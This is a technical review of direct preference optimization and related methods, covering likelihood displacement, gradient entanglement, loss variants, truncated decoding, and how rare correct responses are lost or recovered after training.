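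The DPO loss can fall while the rejected response remains more likely than the preferred one. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines cases where the reference model gives the rejected response a much higher probability. If the preferred response starts at 0.1% and the rejected one at 50%, training could increase the ratio of preferred to rejected probability twentyfold and reduce the loss at β = 1 from 0.69 to 0.05. The rejected response would still be 25 times as likely. A rare correct response may therefore stay rare even when it is labeled as preferred.

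Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove that DPO and RLHF have the same optimum whenever the Bradley-Terry fit is finite, whatever the reference model. Yang and colleagues conclude that the two methods are equivalent only if the reference model isn't too far wrong, but they acknowledge that the KL optimum can leave a pair of responses in the wrong order when the reference model is too far wrong about them. The wrong order therefore seems to come from the KL penalty, which both methods share.

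### A weaker objective with the same loss

Pipano and colleagues prove that the DPO loss also follows from a much weaker objective. The full objective penalizes the policy for moving away from the reference model on every possible response, while the weaker one does so only on responses that appear in the preference data for the prompt. Solving either objective for the scores and inserting them in the Bradley-Terry model gives the same loss. A low DPO loss is therefore no evidence that the policy has stayed near the reference model on unlabeled responses.

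Under the weaker objective, probability can move to unlabeled responses without any penalty. Let r̂ be the highest score among them. A labeled response y then keeps probability only up to the point where

r(y) − β f′(u) = r̂

where u is again the ratio of policy to reference probability. If y scores no higher than r̂, the slope f′(u) must be zero or negative, which puts u at or below the minimum of f. For KL, with f(u) = u log u, the minimum is at 1/e, or about 0.37. Every labeled response, including the preferred one, ends up with at most 37% of its reference probability. The condition on r̂ is mild, because almost all possible responses are unlabeled and one of them is likely to score at least as well.

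The corresponding limit is 0.57 for χPO, the DPO variant with the mixed chi-squared penalty. The limit is 1 for SquaredPO, which uses f(u) = ½(log u)², so the lemma no longer implies a decrease. Pipano and colleagues call a penalty "displacement-resistant" if its minimum is at 1 or higher.

For convex f, the weaker objective also gives exactly zero probability to every unlabeled response that scores below r̂. DPO's standard derivation excludes pruning regularizers, but the same loss is compatible with an objective that prunes nearly every response outside the dataset.

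However, the position of the minimum doesn't reliably indicate how a loss will behave, because it depends on how one writes f. Adding k(u − 1) to f moves the minimum but leaves the full divergence unchanged, since probabilities add up to one. It also leaves the loss unchanged, since the extra k in the slope cancels between the two responses. For instance, the function u log u − u + 1 has its minimum at 1 and produces the ordinary DPO loss. Pipano and colleagues describe their condition as necessary but not proven sufficient, and this example shows that it isn't sufficient. The lemma establishes that the DPO loss permits severe displacement, but explaining why displacement happens requires looking at how training changes a model's parameters.

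### Similar responses and lost refusals

Displacement can occur because all of a language model's responses depend on the same weights, and a change aimed at one affects the rest. If every response had its own adjustable parameter, as in a softmax over a short list, a DPO step would raise the preferred response's parameter, lower the rejected one's by the same amount, and leave the others alone. The preferred response would then always gain probability.

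Razin and colleagues isolated the effect by training on one prompt at a time, with one-token answers. The model had to agree or disagree with statements in the prompts. When they trained OLMo-1B, a small open model, to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell on average from 0.85 to a low of 0.01, and the probability of "Yes" rose sharply. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39, while tokens such as "Maybe" and "No" became more likely.

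Their explanation starts from how a model chooses a token. The model represents the text so far as a vector, the hidden embedding, and scores each token in its vocabulary by comparing that token's vector with the embedding. A DPO step moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's vector, and the scores of tokens whose vectors point in this direction rise most. When the two tokens have similar meanings, their vectors largely cancel, and the remainder may have little to do with the preferred token. In a simplified picture, tokens lie on a line from strong denial to strong agreement, with "Never" further towards denial than "No". If "No" is preferred and "Never" is rejected, the step points towards "Yes".

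For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity measure called the CHES score. It adds up the hidden embeddings along each response, takes the inner product of the two sums, and subtracts the squared length of the preferred response's sum. They trained models on groups of 512 pairs with different CHES scores. Training on high-scoring pairs made the preferred responses less likely, while training on low-scoring pairs made them more likely. The number of edits between the two responses didn't predict the effect.

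They then tested whether displacement could remove a behavior that training was meant to strengthen. They took unsafe prompts from a benchmark, sampled two responses per prompt from each of two chat models, and labeled refusals as preferred, using a reward model to break ties. For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals, so most pairs trained the model to prefer one refusal over another.

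| Model | Refusal rate before DPO | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B-IT | 80.5% | 54.8% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 74.4% | 33.4% |

These rates are for the training prompts, and the drops on held-out prompts were similar. Some of the probability lost by the preferred refusals went to harmful answers, even though no pair favored a harmful answer over a refusal. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores prevented the drop. Adding a fine-tuning term that directly raises the preferred response's probability also prevented it, but filtering increased refusals more.

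This is strong evidence that DPO can suppress a correct behavior that the labels support. But both models refused most of the prompts before training, so the behavior wasn't rare, and the experiment doesn't show how a correct response that starts at 1% would fare.

### Gradient entanglement

Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, give a general condition for displacement. Let g_w and g_l be the gradients of the preferred and rejected responses' log-probabilities, meaning the directions in parameter space that would raise each one fastest. After one small DPO step,

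change in log π(y_w) ≈ C (‖g_w‖² − g_w·g_l)

change in log π(y_l) ≈ C (g_w·g_l − ‖g_l‖²)

where C is positive and g_w·g_l measures how far the two gradients point the same way. Suppose that ‖g_w‖² = 4, ‖g_l‖² = 9 and g_w·g_l = 5. The preferred response's log-probability then changes by −C and the rejected one's by −4C. The gap widens, as the loss requires, while both responses become less likely. With the two lengths swapped, both would become more likely. Yuan and colleagues call this coupling *gradient entanglement*, and they often found the rejected response's gradient to be the longer one.

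In one experiment, GPT-2 small was trained on preference pairs that named the sentiment of a short text. When the responses were just "Positive" and "Negative", the correct one gained probability. When the same words followed both labels, the correct response lost probability, and it lost more when the shared ending was longer. Two mathematical solutions that differ in one step and then continue alike have a similar structure.

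The one-word result seems to contradict Razin and colleagues' experiments with single tokens, probably because Yuan and colleagues' proof for single tokens holds the hidden embeddings fixed. In Razin and colleagues' account, a change in the hidden embedding raises the probability of unrelated tokens.

Lowering the probability of a rejected response can also lower the probability of rare alternatives that nobody labeled. After two responses diverge, training only pushes down the remaining tokens of the rejected one. Suppose that at some position the rejected token has a probability of 28%, a common alternative 70% and a rare correct alternative 2%. Gradient descent on the rejected token raises every other token's logit in proportion to that token's current probability. One step of size 1 moves the common token to 90%, the rejected one to 8.7% and the rare one to 1.3%, so the rare token loses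 about a third of its probability even though it appeared in no comparison. *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2025) lists this "squeezing effect" among the published explanations of displacement.

Won, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Information*, propose a nearly opposite account. They represent what a model learns from preferences as the distribution proportional to π/π_ref. Training sharpens the policy when this distribution is concentrated on few responses and smooths it when the distribution is spread widely. In the second case, the preferred responses lose probability because many others gain it. They argue that the distribution is widely spread for general instruction-following data, and report experiments that support this.

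Squeezing would make rare responses rarer, while smoothing could make some of them more common. Both can lower the preferred response's probability, so that drop, the usual evidence of displacement, can't show whether the model's range of answers has narrowed. Researchers would have to look at which responses became more likely.

### What the variants change

Researchers have proposed many modifications of DPO. The table compares them by what each loss does to three kinds of response.

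| Method | Rejected response | Preferred response | Unlabeled responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Falls without limit | Can fall | No direct constraint |
| IPO | Falls until the gap reaches its target | Can fall | No direct constraint |
| χPO | Falls almost as under DPO | Can fall, and needs a larger score to rise far | No direct constraint |
| SquaredPO | Falls, but a small drop nearly satisfies the loss | Can fall, and the loss stops favoring a rise beyond 2.7 times the reference | No direct constraint |
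| DPO-Positive | Falls as under DPO | Incurs a penalty below its reference probability | No direct constraint |
| Cal-DPO | Has its own target level | Has its own target level | No direct constraint |
| SimPO | Average log-probability per token falls | Average can fall | No direct constraint, and no reference model |
| KTO | Has its own term, which levels off | Has its own term, which levels off | No direct constraint |
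| Proximalized preference optimization | Ends below a common baseline but above zero | Ends above the baseline | Total probability tied to the reference |

The losses differ greatly in how far a rejected response's probability must fall before the loss becomes small. Assuming the preferred response keeps its reference probability, the next table shows the fraction of its own reference probability that the rejected response keeps when the loss implies odds of 100 to 1 in favor of the preferred one. IPO does not define such odds, so the table shows the fraction at its target margin instead.

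| Loss | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 10⁻²⁰ | 10⁻²⁰⁰ |
| χPO | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ | 3 × 10⁻²⁰⁰ |
| IPO | 0.007 | 2 × 10⁻²² |
| SquaredPO | 0.06 | 0.01 |

No real training run would reach 10⁻²⁰⁰, but at β = 0.01 the DPO loss keeps pushing the response's probability down long after the response has become practically impossible to sample. χPO does no more than DPO to prevent this for a rejected response, because its penalty behaves like KL near zero.

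SquaredPO behaves differently from DPO because it scores a response as β log(u)/u instead of β log u, where u is the response's probability divided by its probability under the reference model. Pipano and colleagues interpret this as DPO with an adaptive β that increases as a response becomes less likely. The formula also limits gains, because log(u)/u peaks at u = e. Once a preferred response is about 2.7 times as likely as it was under the reference model, making it more likely increases the loss. A rare correct response is therefore safer under SquaredPO when it is the rejected response in a pair, but this loss alone can't make it common even when it is preferred.

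DPO-Positive and several related methods directly protect the preferred response from losing probability. In tests by Yuan and colleagues on a summarization dataset, methods of this kind raised the probability of preferred responses, whereas DPO lowered the probability of both preferred and rejected responses. SimPO, which compares average log-probabilities per token so that long responses don't dominate, also lowered those averages for both responses. According to the same analysis, any change that makes it easier for the preferred response's probability to rise makes it harder for the rejected response's probability to fall, which would help a correct response that raters had rejected.

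Unlabeled responses can lose probability even when the preferred response is protected. If the preferred response rises from 10% to 60% and the rejected one falls from 10% to zero, the combined probability of all other responses drops from 80% to 40%. Some methods therefore add a fine-tuning term over samples from the reference model instead of over preferred responses. This term amounts to a forward KL penalty and covers unlabeled responses, though rare ones seldom appear in the samples. Huang and colleagues prove that DPO with this term still lacks their guarantee against inflated scores unless the set of possible policies satisfies a convexity condition that language models don't meet.

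Guo and colleagues address unlabeled responses most directly. They split the DPO loss into a part that uses the preference labels and a regularizer that doesn't. Standard DPO computes both from labeled responses only, and they argue that this is why it doesn't constrain absolute probabilities. With the full regularizer, all unlabeled responses have the same ratio of policy to reference probability, while preferred responses have a higher ratio and rejected ones a lower ratio. Rare unlabeled responses would then stay as likely, relative to common unlabeled ones, as they were under the reference model.

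Computing the full regularizer would require a sum over every possible response, so the practical method, PRO, treats all unlabeled responses as a single item. For paired data, one version amounts to DPO with extra comparisons in which each labeled response ties with this item. The approximation fixes the total probability of the unlabeled responses but not how it is divided among them, so a rare correct response could still lose its probability to a common one.

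### SquaredPO and χPO in a summarization test

Pipano and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on pairs of summaries of Reddit posts for four epochs, with β = 0.01. GPT-4 then compared the trained models' summaries of 512 other posts with the starting model's.

| Epochs | DPO | χPO | SquaredPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8% | 51.2% | 50.8% |
| 2 | 45.0% | 48.9% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 34.7% | 48.3% | 51.0% |

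After one epoch, DPO, χPO and SquaredPO were nearly equal, and they also scored about the same on two standard chat benchmarks. With more training, DPO became much worse than the model it started from, χPO became slightly worse, and SquaredPO stayed level.

Of the preferred responses that lost probability in the first epoch, 99.63% kept losing it in each of the next three epochs under DPO, compared with 4.21% under SquaredPO. Preferred responses still lost probability under SquaredPO, but the losses were smaller and often reversed. In a second setting, with the much smaller Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct and a general chat dataset, the figures were 35.57% under DPO and 1.64% under SquaredPO. SquaredPO did better in both settings, but the continued decline under DPO was nearly universal only in the first.

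SquaredPO's win rate stayed near 50% after every epoch, which may mean that the loss is robust, or that it changed the model too little to make it better or worse. The researchers used standard DPO settings and didn't tune them for SquaredPO, so a fairer comparison might favor it more. χPO's loss pushes rejected responses down almost as hard as DPO's, yet χPO's win rate fell far less. This fits Huang and colleagues' view that much of the damage comes from responses that gain too much probability.

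The win rates come from one model and one dataset, and all the training used low-rank adaptation, which adjusts a small set of added parameters and leaves the original weights fixed. The tests also didn't measure diversity. A model could keep its win rate while losing unusual good summaries, because a judge who sees one summary per post can't tell that the model no longer produces others.

### What researchers have tested

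Studies of most of these methods measure win rates, benchmark scores or the probabilities of labeled responses, and provide very little evidence on the loss of rare behaviors. The refusal experiment comes closest to measuring that loss, and it covers DPO, DPO with a fine-tuning term, and filtered data. Razin and colleagues also found displacement under IPO in their single-token tests, which suggests that a finite target for the gap doesn't by itself protect the preferred response. Wang and colleagues compared output diversity across several f-divergences, but they used open-ended text, where nobody can verify which lost responses were correct.

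Guo and colleagues evaluated PRO by win rate, response length and benchmark scores. When they trained the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model on a dataset of human preferences, DPO made responses much longer and lowered the win rate. With KTO, which learns from single responses labeled good or bad, average response length roughly doubled from 114 to 236, and the win rate also fell. With PRO, both measures stayed close to their initial values. On another model and dataset, PRO matched or beat DPO on most benchmarks. These results show better control over drift, but we can't tell from them whether the models still produced uncommon correct answers.

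*Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter-If You Train Them Right* (2026) compares its method, MixDPO, with DPO-Positive and with DPO plus a likelihood term. MixDPO trains on difficult pairs instead of discarding them. It achieved better alignment performance than the other two, but the comparison did not measure coverage of rare answers. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) still describes displacement as a critical issue for DPO and its variants. It proposes treating each pair as a noisy signal of whether a small change to the model is an improvement, and favoring changes that make the preferred response more likely and the rejected one less likely.

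*Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) introduces a loss that weakens the downward push on the rejected response depending on the pair's current probabilities, which also keeps the preferred response's training signal from fading too early. This gate could help a correct response that lost its only comparison, since the loss would stop pushing it down before it became unreachable. It would also protect wrong responses, because the gate does not depend on whether the rejected response is correct.

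## When a very small probability amounts to deletion

A language model cannot by itself give a response a probability of exactly zero. The network computes a finite number, called a logit, for every token, and a softmax turns these logits into positive probabilities. Every finite response that the generation rules permit therefore keeps some probability, as Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) note in *The Invisible Leash*. Exact zeros in deployed models arise after the softmax, mainly from the decoding rule and occasionally from limited number precision.

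### Decoding rules cut by probability

Truncated decoding sets the probabilities of the least likely tokens to zero at each step, rescales the rest and samples from them. The table shows the results of four common truncation rules when the top token has a probability of 96% and the next one 4%.

| Rule | Tokens it keeps | Does the 4% token survive? |
|---|---|---|
| Top-k, k = 40 | The 40 most likely | Yes |
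| Top-p, p = 0.95 | The smallest set of most likely tokens that reaches 95% | No |
| Min-p, 0.05 | Those at least 5% as likely as the top token | No |
| ε-sampling, ε = 0.0003 | Those above 0.03% | Yes |

*Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (Hewitt, Manning and Liang, 2022) reports that GPT-2 large assigns a 96% probability to "Trump" after the word "Donald". Top-p sampling at 0.95 therefore removes every other continuation, so a text that opens with "Donald" can't be about Donald Duck.

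The chi-squared cutoff removes responses with low scores, regardless of how common they are. These decoding rules don't use a score, so they remove rare tokens even when those tokens are good. Preference training can therefore cause top-p to remove a correct opening token just by lowering its probability from 10% to 4%.

Raising the temperature doesn't always bring the token back. With top-p and min-p, the result depends on whether temperature is applied before or after truncation (La Rosa, 2026, *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling*). In the two-token case, a temperature of 1.3 lowers the top token from 96% to 92%, so top-p applied afterwards keeps both tokens. The widely used program llama.cpp truncates first by default, which removes the 4% token at any temperature.

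A model's training loss on an observed word is −log of the word's probability, which grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. Hewitt and colleagues argue that models therefore learn to put a little probability on almost everything, including nonsense, which is a good reason to truncate. *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2023) proves that if a model underestimates true log-probabilities by at most δ, a threshold of 1 − e^(−δ) removes every token that the true distribution rules out. With δ = 0.05, the threshold is 4.9%. Truncation at this threshold also removes any legitimate tokens below it.

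The measured benefit of truncation depends on the model. La Rosa compared truncation rules with plain sampling on 50 questions from each of two benchmarks. On six models whose accuracy held up as temperature rose, no rule clearly improved on plain sampling at temperatures of 0.7 or 1.0. The largest gain was 3.3 points, although the confidence bound allows for 9. Switching truncation off on such models would bring back rare tokens with little apparent loss of accuracy.

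Numerical precision matters much less. Many samplers add random noise to each token's log-probability and pick the token with the largest sum. In 32-bit arithmetic that noise can't exceed about 16.6, so a token hundreds of millions of times less likely than the top one is almost never picked. *Masked Diffusion Models are Secretly Time-Agnostic Masked Models* (2024) found that this cap acted like a lower temperature in diffusion language models, which may draw tokens over thousands of steps, but caused no notable problem in ordinary token-by-token generation. *GRAFT* (2026) tested a standard 32-bit sampler on a synthetic distribution and found that it gave the tail 99.3% of its correct probability, which is within the margin of error of 100%.

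### Effective support

*Effective support* is the set of responses likely to appear within a stated number of samples under stated decoding settings. A response with probability p appears at least once in n independent samples with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n.

| Probability per sample | Seen in 16 samples | Seen in 256 | Seen in 8,192 | Samples for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 28% | 99.4% | Almost 100% | 149 |
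| 0.5% | 7.7% | 72% | Almost 100% | 598 |
| 0.001% | 0.02% | 0.3% | 7.9% | About 300,000 |

These are roughly the probabilities of the underrated response C in the earlier example, under the reference model and under the KL optimum at β = 0.5 and β = 0.1. With 256 samples, C is nearly certain to appear in the first case, likely to appear in the second, and practically absent in the third, though it stays in the exact support in all three.

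Whether a probability of 0.001% amounts to deletion depends on how many times the model answers the prompt. Someone who asks once will almost certainly not see the response. A service that answers the same prompt a million times will produce it about ten times, which is good if the response is an unusual proof but bad if it is dangerous advice.

The relevant probability is the total for all texts that express the same answer, method or opinion, because any particular long text is improbable. A text of 200 tokens, each with a probability of 90%, has a probability of only 7 × 10⁻¹⁰. Wu and colleagues therefore add up the probability of all correct responses to a question and check whether the total exceeds a threshold.

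### What full support proves

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* proves that KL regularization keeps every response possible, so the policy cannot put all its probability on one response. But the proof sets no lower limit on the other responses' probabilities, and the paper notes that the policy concentrates on the best-scoring actions as the KL penalty's coefficient goes to zero.

The paper's own settings show how weak the guarantee can be. It trains one model to write subtly wrong reasoning steps and another to catch them, with rewards between −1 and 1. The KL penalty and the entropy bonus each have a coefficient of 0.01, for a total of 0.02. At the optimum, a gap of 1 in expected reward therefore multiplies the ratio of two responses' probabilities by e^50, or about 5 × 10²¹, and the largest possible gap, 2, multiplies it by about 3 × 10⁴³. A gap of 0.1 multiplies it by only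 about 150, and real training may stop well short of the optimum. But the theorem would still hold if all responses except one had a combined probability of 10⁻²⁰.

*Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (Dang, Baek and colleagues, 2025) analyzes a softmax policy that chooses among several equally good options and one bad one. Without a KL penalty, and with small enough steps, two standard reinforcement-learning algorithms eventually put nearly all the probability on a single good option, and chance affects which one. Every option still has a positive probability at every step.

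With a KL penalty, one of the two algorithms provably converges to a policy that keeps the good options in their original proportions, as the KL formula predicts for options with equal scores.

### Why on-policy training rarely revives a lost response

A response with a tiny probability could in principle recover if its score were corrected and training continued. But reinforcement learning on language models is usually *on-policy*, meaning that the model learns from responses it has just sampled. *F-GRPO* (2026) describes the standard procedure, in which the algorithm draws a group of responses to each prompt and rewards the correct ones. With groups of 16, a response with a 2% probability appears in more than one group in four, while one with a 0.001% probability appears in about one in 6,250.

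If each response had its own logit, the average on-policy update to the logit of response y would be proportional to

π(y) · (r(y) − r̄)

where r̄ is the policy's average score. A perfect score barely helps when π(y) is 10⁻⁵, and at exactly zero the update is zero as well. Fine-tuning on a written example of y would instead give an update proportional to 1 − π(y), which is largest when the response is rare. At 10⁻⁵ the example's push is about 100,000 times stronger. Developers who know which response is missing can therefore put it back with examples, but the model is very unlikely to rediscover it by sampling.

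Meanwhile, the sampled responses keep changing the policy. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm, compares each response with the others in its group, so a group in which every response fails gives no training signal. When some succeed, they gain probability, often at the expense of correct responses that weren't sampled. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) reports that where correct solutions have low probability, training tends to reinforce the model's most confident responses even if they are wrong. According to *Beyond the Sampled Token* (2025), penalizing a sampled token doesn't help much either, because of the squeezing effect described earlier. More training of the same kind should usually widen the gap between the responses that are sampled and those that aren't.

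An exception is that training on one problem can make a method more likely on another, because the model uses the same weights for every prompt. Wu and colleagues found some questions that only the trained model solved.

Sparse policies have a stricter form of the same problem. *Enforcing KL Regularization in General Tsallis Entropy Reinforcement Learning via Advantage Learning* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) explains that a softmax policy still sometimes tries a good action whose estimated value is temporarily too low, which corrects the estimate, while a sparsemax policy may never try it. According to the paper, sparsemax methods of this type usually perform worse than those using Shannon entropy because of "insufficient exploration".

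That explanation is plausible, but their experiments are weak evidence for it. They report that a strong existing algorithm failed to learn even a simple pole-balancing task with the sparse entropy, and they trace the failure to a term containing the logarithm of the policy, which is undefined at zero. Their agents also took some actions at random, which reduces the effect of the zeros. Sparse policies did better than softmax ones in the earlier experiments on tasks with many actions, so exact zeros don't always hurt performance.

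### What brings a response back

Zhou and Li (2026), in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, compared several remedies on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine three or four numbers to reach a target. A program can list every valid solution, so the share a model finds can be measured. They trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-3B, with a verifier, then tried to recover solutions that an early checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) had found but the late one no longer found.

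| Change to the late model | Correct on one sample | Share of solutions found in 64 samples |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.8% | 11.1% |
| Prompt asks for a different method | 28.2% | 12.5% |
| Temperature raised from 0.7 to 1.0 | 26.4% | 12.7% |
| Layers 20–28 blended with the early checkpoint | 30.5% | 15.2% |
| Half the samples come from the early checkpoint | 16.1% | 21.1% |

Changing the prompt or temperature recovered little, and 33 problems that the early checkpoint had solved stayed unsolved after 2,048 attempts each. The standard setting was top-p at 0.9, which removes tokens below the cutoff, so no number of samples can recover them. The narrowing reportedly also occurs under other decoding settings, so truncation is probably not the whole cause.

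The late model could still complete many of the missing solutions. Zhou and Li tested 28 openings (a first number and an operation) that the early checkpoint had used but the late one had not produced in 320 samples. Given one of these openings, the late model reached a valid solution 53% of the time, compared with 48% for the early checkpoint. On two mathematics benchmarks, the trained model answered correctly 85% and 71% of the time when given a first calculation it had stopped producing. Training had made the model unlikely to begin these solutions but had preserved most of its ability to finish them. Recovering them this way requires knowing which opening is missing.

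Raising the temperature has a drawback that this experiment hardly shows. Suppose a solution depends on a token with a probability of 0.001%, and one other token has nearly all the rest. A temperature of 1.3 raises the rare token's probability to about 0.014%, which cuts the samples needed for a 95% chance of drawing it from 300,000 to about 21,000. But it also flattens the distribution at every other step. When the temperature rose from 0.7 to 1.3, six of La Rosa's thirteen models lost 17 to 38 points on a multiple-choice benchmark, mostly because they ran on until the token limit or never stated an answer. Truncation recovered most of that accuracy by discarding unlikely tokens again.

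Averaging weights avoids some of this tradeoff. Dang and colleagues fine-tuned small models on worked mathematics solutions and saw pass@1 rise while pass@k at larger k fell. They then averaged the weights of a late checkpoint with those of the first. This almost completely restored pass@k and also improved pass@1. None of the temperatures they tried, up to 1.6, did as well, and min-p didn't help. Reinforcement learning that started from the averaged model also reached higher accuracy with less data.

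They attribute the gain to how success is spread across problems. A model that solves each of two problems half the time has a pass@10 of 99.9%. A model that always solves one and never the other has the same pass@1, but its pass@10 is 50%. Long fine-tuning pushed the success rates on individual problems towards these extremes. Higher temperature reduced the spread but lowered average accuracy, while weight averaging reduced the spread and raised average accuracy.

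Ordinary decoding also misses correct answers that a model could give. Dang and colleagues estimated that a model's four most probable distinct final answers would include the correct one 83% of the time, compared with 67% for four attempts under top-k, top-p or min-p, where samples often repeat an answer.

Drawing more samples or raising the temperature can recover a response only if it still has positive probability after truncation. An earlier checkpoint can supply a response that the final model has lost altogether, but only to someone who has the old weights, and people who use a model through a company's interface usually don't. The evidence that these methods work after preference training is also indirect. Dang and colleagues repaired a loss caused by supervised fine-tuning, and Zhou and Li repaired one caused by training with a verifier. Neither group tested these methods on a model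 trained with DPO or with a learned reward model.

### How to check for a lost behavior

The most direct test is to sample both models many times with the same decoding settings and compare pass@k at large k. The results should be compared question by question, because the total can stay the same while the set of solved questions changes. Wu and colleagues describe a model that solved 12 questions before training and 12 after, with only 10 in common.

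Pass@k has two weaknesses here. It counts a question as solved if any correct answer appears, so it can't detect the loss of an unusual method while the usual one survives. Detecting that loss requires counting distinct solutions, as Zhou and Li did. Verifier errors also accumulate with more samples. If the verifier accepts a wrong response once in 10,000 samples, a model that never solves a problem still has a 56% chance of appearing to solve it within 8,192.

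Failing to see a response in samples is weaker evidence of deletion than it looks. If the response appears in none of n samples, the 95% upper bound on its probability is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n. That bound is 17% for 16 samples, 1.2% for 256, and 0.037% for 8,192.

Chance also produces apparent losses. Suppose each of 1,000 questions has a correct response with a probability of 1% in both models. With 256 samples per model, about 70 of these responses will appear only in the reference model's samples, and about 70 only in the trained model's. A count of losses therefore means little without the count of gains or a second run of the reference model for comparison.

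Suppose the reference model produces a particular response five times and the trained model never does, in the same number of samples. If the two models were equally likely to produce it, all five would come from the reference model only about 3% of the time. A 95% chance of seeing the reference model produce the response at least five times requires about 9.2/p samples from each model, where p is the reference probability. Even if the trained model has lost the response completely, that is about 460 samples for a 2% response and 1,800 for a 0.5% one. For a 0.001% response it is over 900,000, which makes sampling impractical.

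Scoring a known response avoids that limit. Its probability is the product of the probabilities the model assigns to each successive token, which can be computed even when the result is as small as 10⁻²⁹. Zhou and Li scored 1,530 valid Countdown solutions under an early and a late checkpoint. Between the two, each token in the opening became about 90 times less likely on average, while each later token became only about 1.3 times less likely.

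The result depends heavily on which texts are scored. Wu and colleagues scored solutions written by two other models, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4. On competition problems that only the untrained model had solved, perplexity on Claude's solutions rose from 1.70 to 2.12. (Perplexity is the inverse of the typical probability per token, so a higher value means a less likely text.) But it also rose, from 8.76 to 14.91, on problems that neither the untrained nor the trained model had solved, so part of the increase may reflect a general move away from Claude's style. A fair test needs control texts in the same style, or correct solutions that the reference model wrote itself.

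Forward KL is a broader check, and it can be estimated by scoring the reference model's samples under both models. It becomes large when the trained model gives almost no probability to something the reference model produces. The estimate should use probabilities from before truncation, because a single sample that truncation rules out makes it infinite.

The overall forward KL can be misleading because it includes bad responses, which training is supposed to suppress. In the earlier four-response example, at β = 0.1 under reverse KL, the wrong response D contributes 69% of the forward KL and the correct response C only 14%. If a verifier exists, it is better to average over only the correct samples and to look at the largest individual ratios. This check still covers only responses that the reference model produces often enough to sample, so rarer ones have to come from a list of known answers.

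## Removing wrong answers while keeping rare right ones

A verifier that never made mistakes would remove the main objection to pruning. It could delete every wrong answer to a problem and let the correct answers share the freed probability in their original proportions. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, propose this as the ideal target for training with a verifier:

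p*(y) = π_ref(y) · v(y) / A

Here v(y) is 1 if the answer y is correct and 0 if it is wrong. A is the reference model's accuracy on the problem, the total probability it assigns to correct answers.

Filtering divides every correct answer's probability by the reference model's probability of solving the problem. An unusual but correct proof with a probability of 2% rises to 4% if the model solves the problem half the time, and to 40% if it solves it 5% of the time. No correct answer loses probability, so exact filtering can't lower pass@k for any k.

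Anyone with the verifier can sample from this target without training by drawing answers from the reference model until the verifier accepts one, which takes 1/A draws on average. Training is supposed to make a single draw enough, including on new problems.

### The filtered target as a limit

With scores of 0 and 1, the KL formula gives

- correct answers: π_ref(y) · e^(1/β) / (A e^(1/β) + 1 − A)
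- wrong answers: π_ref(y) / (A e^(1/β) + 1 − A)

As β approaches zero, the total probability of wrong answers also approaches zero, while the correct answers keep the same proportions relative to one another. Kruszewski and colleagues use this to prove that the KL optimum converges to the filtered target.

β has to be smaller for problems that the reference model solves less often. Dymetman calculates that 90% accuracy requires β = 0.23 if the reference model is right 10% of the time, and β = 0.45 if it is right half the time. At β = 0.1, the optimum is 99.6% accurate on a problem that the reference model solves once in a hundred attempts.

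The filtered target is also the closest always-correct policy to the reference model. Dymetman's proof is short. For a correct answer, π_ref(y) equals A · p*(y). Substituting this into the KL divergence of any always-correct policy q from the reference model gives

KL(q, π_ref) = KL(q, p*) + log(1/A)

The last term is the same for every such policy, and the first is zero only when q is the filtered target. In the earlier five-response example, where A is 0.5, the filtered target's KL divergence from the reference model is 0.69, compared with 1.51 for a policy that always gives response 2, the most likely correct one. Replacing KL with any other penalty whose f is strictly convex and finite at zero selects the same policy, because the penalty is lowest when the probabilities of all correct answers rise by the same factor.

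### Approaching the target from different directions

Reinforcement learning with a verifier often raises pass@1 while lowering pass@k at large k. Sampling from the filtered target would never have this effect. Kruszewski and colleagues attribute it to how training approaches the target. KL-regularized training is equivalent to minimizing the reverse KL from the policy to the KL optimum. As β shrinks, the penalty for wrong answers grows in proportion to 1/β, while the penalty for neglecting some correct answers does not. They argue that a model unable to match the target exactly will therefore produce fewer errors but less varied answers.

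Their alternative, α-DPG, compares the policy with the filtered target through a divergence that has an adjustable parameter α. At α = 0 it is forward KL, and as α approaches 1 it becomes reverse KL. (The earlier power divergences use the same parameter, but there they measured distance from the reference model.) Each sampled answer gets the reward

(p*(y)/π(y))^(1−α) − 1

with a cap of 10 to keep training stable. A wrong answer gets −1 at any α. Suppose the policy produces a correct answer only a quarter as often as the target does. Its reward is 3 at α = 0, 1.8 at α = 0.25 and almost zero at α = 0.999. A correct answer that the policy produces four times too often gets −0.75, −0.65 and almost zero. A low α therefore favors correct answers that the policy neglects. Near α = 1, all correct answers get nearly the same reward, and the method becomes ordinary reinforcement learning.

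A toy case from the same paper shows the tradeoff. There are three responses, two of them correct, and the target gives each correct one 50%. One candidate policy gives all three about a third each, so it is wrong 34% of the time. Another gives the correct ones 80% and 10%, so it is wrong 10% of the time. Forward KL ranks the even policy as closer to the target, with a divergence of 0.42 compared with 0.57 for the other policy. At α = 0.9 the order reverses, and the even policy's divergence is 3.47 compared with 1.33.

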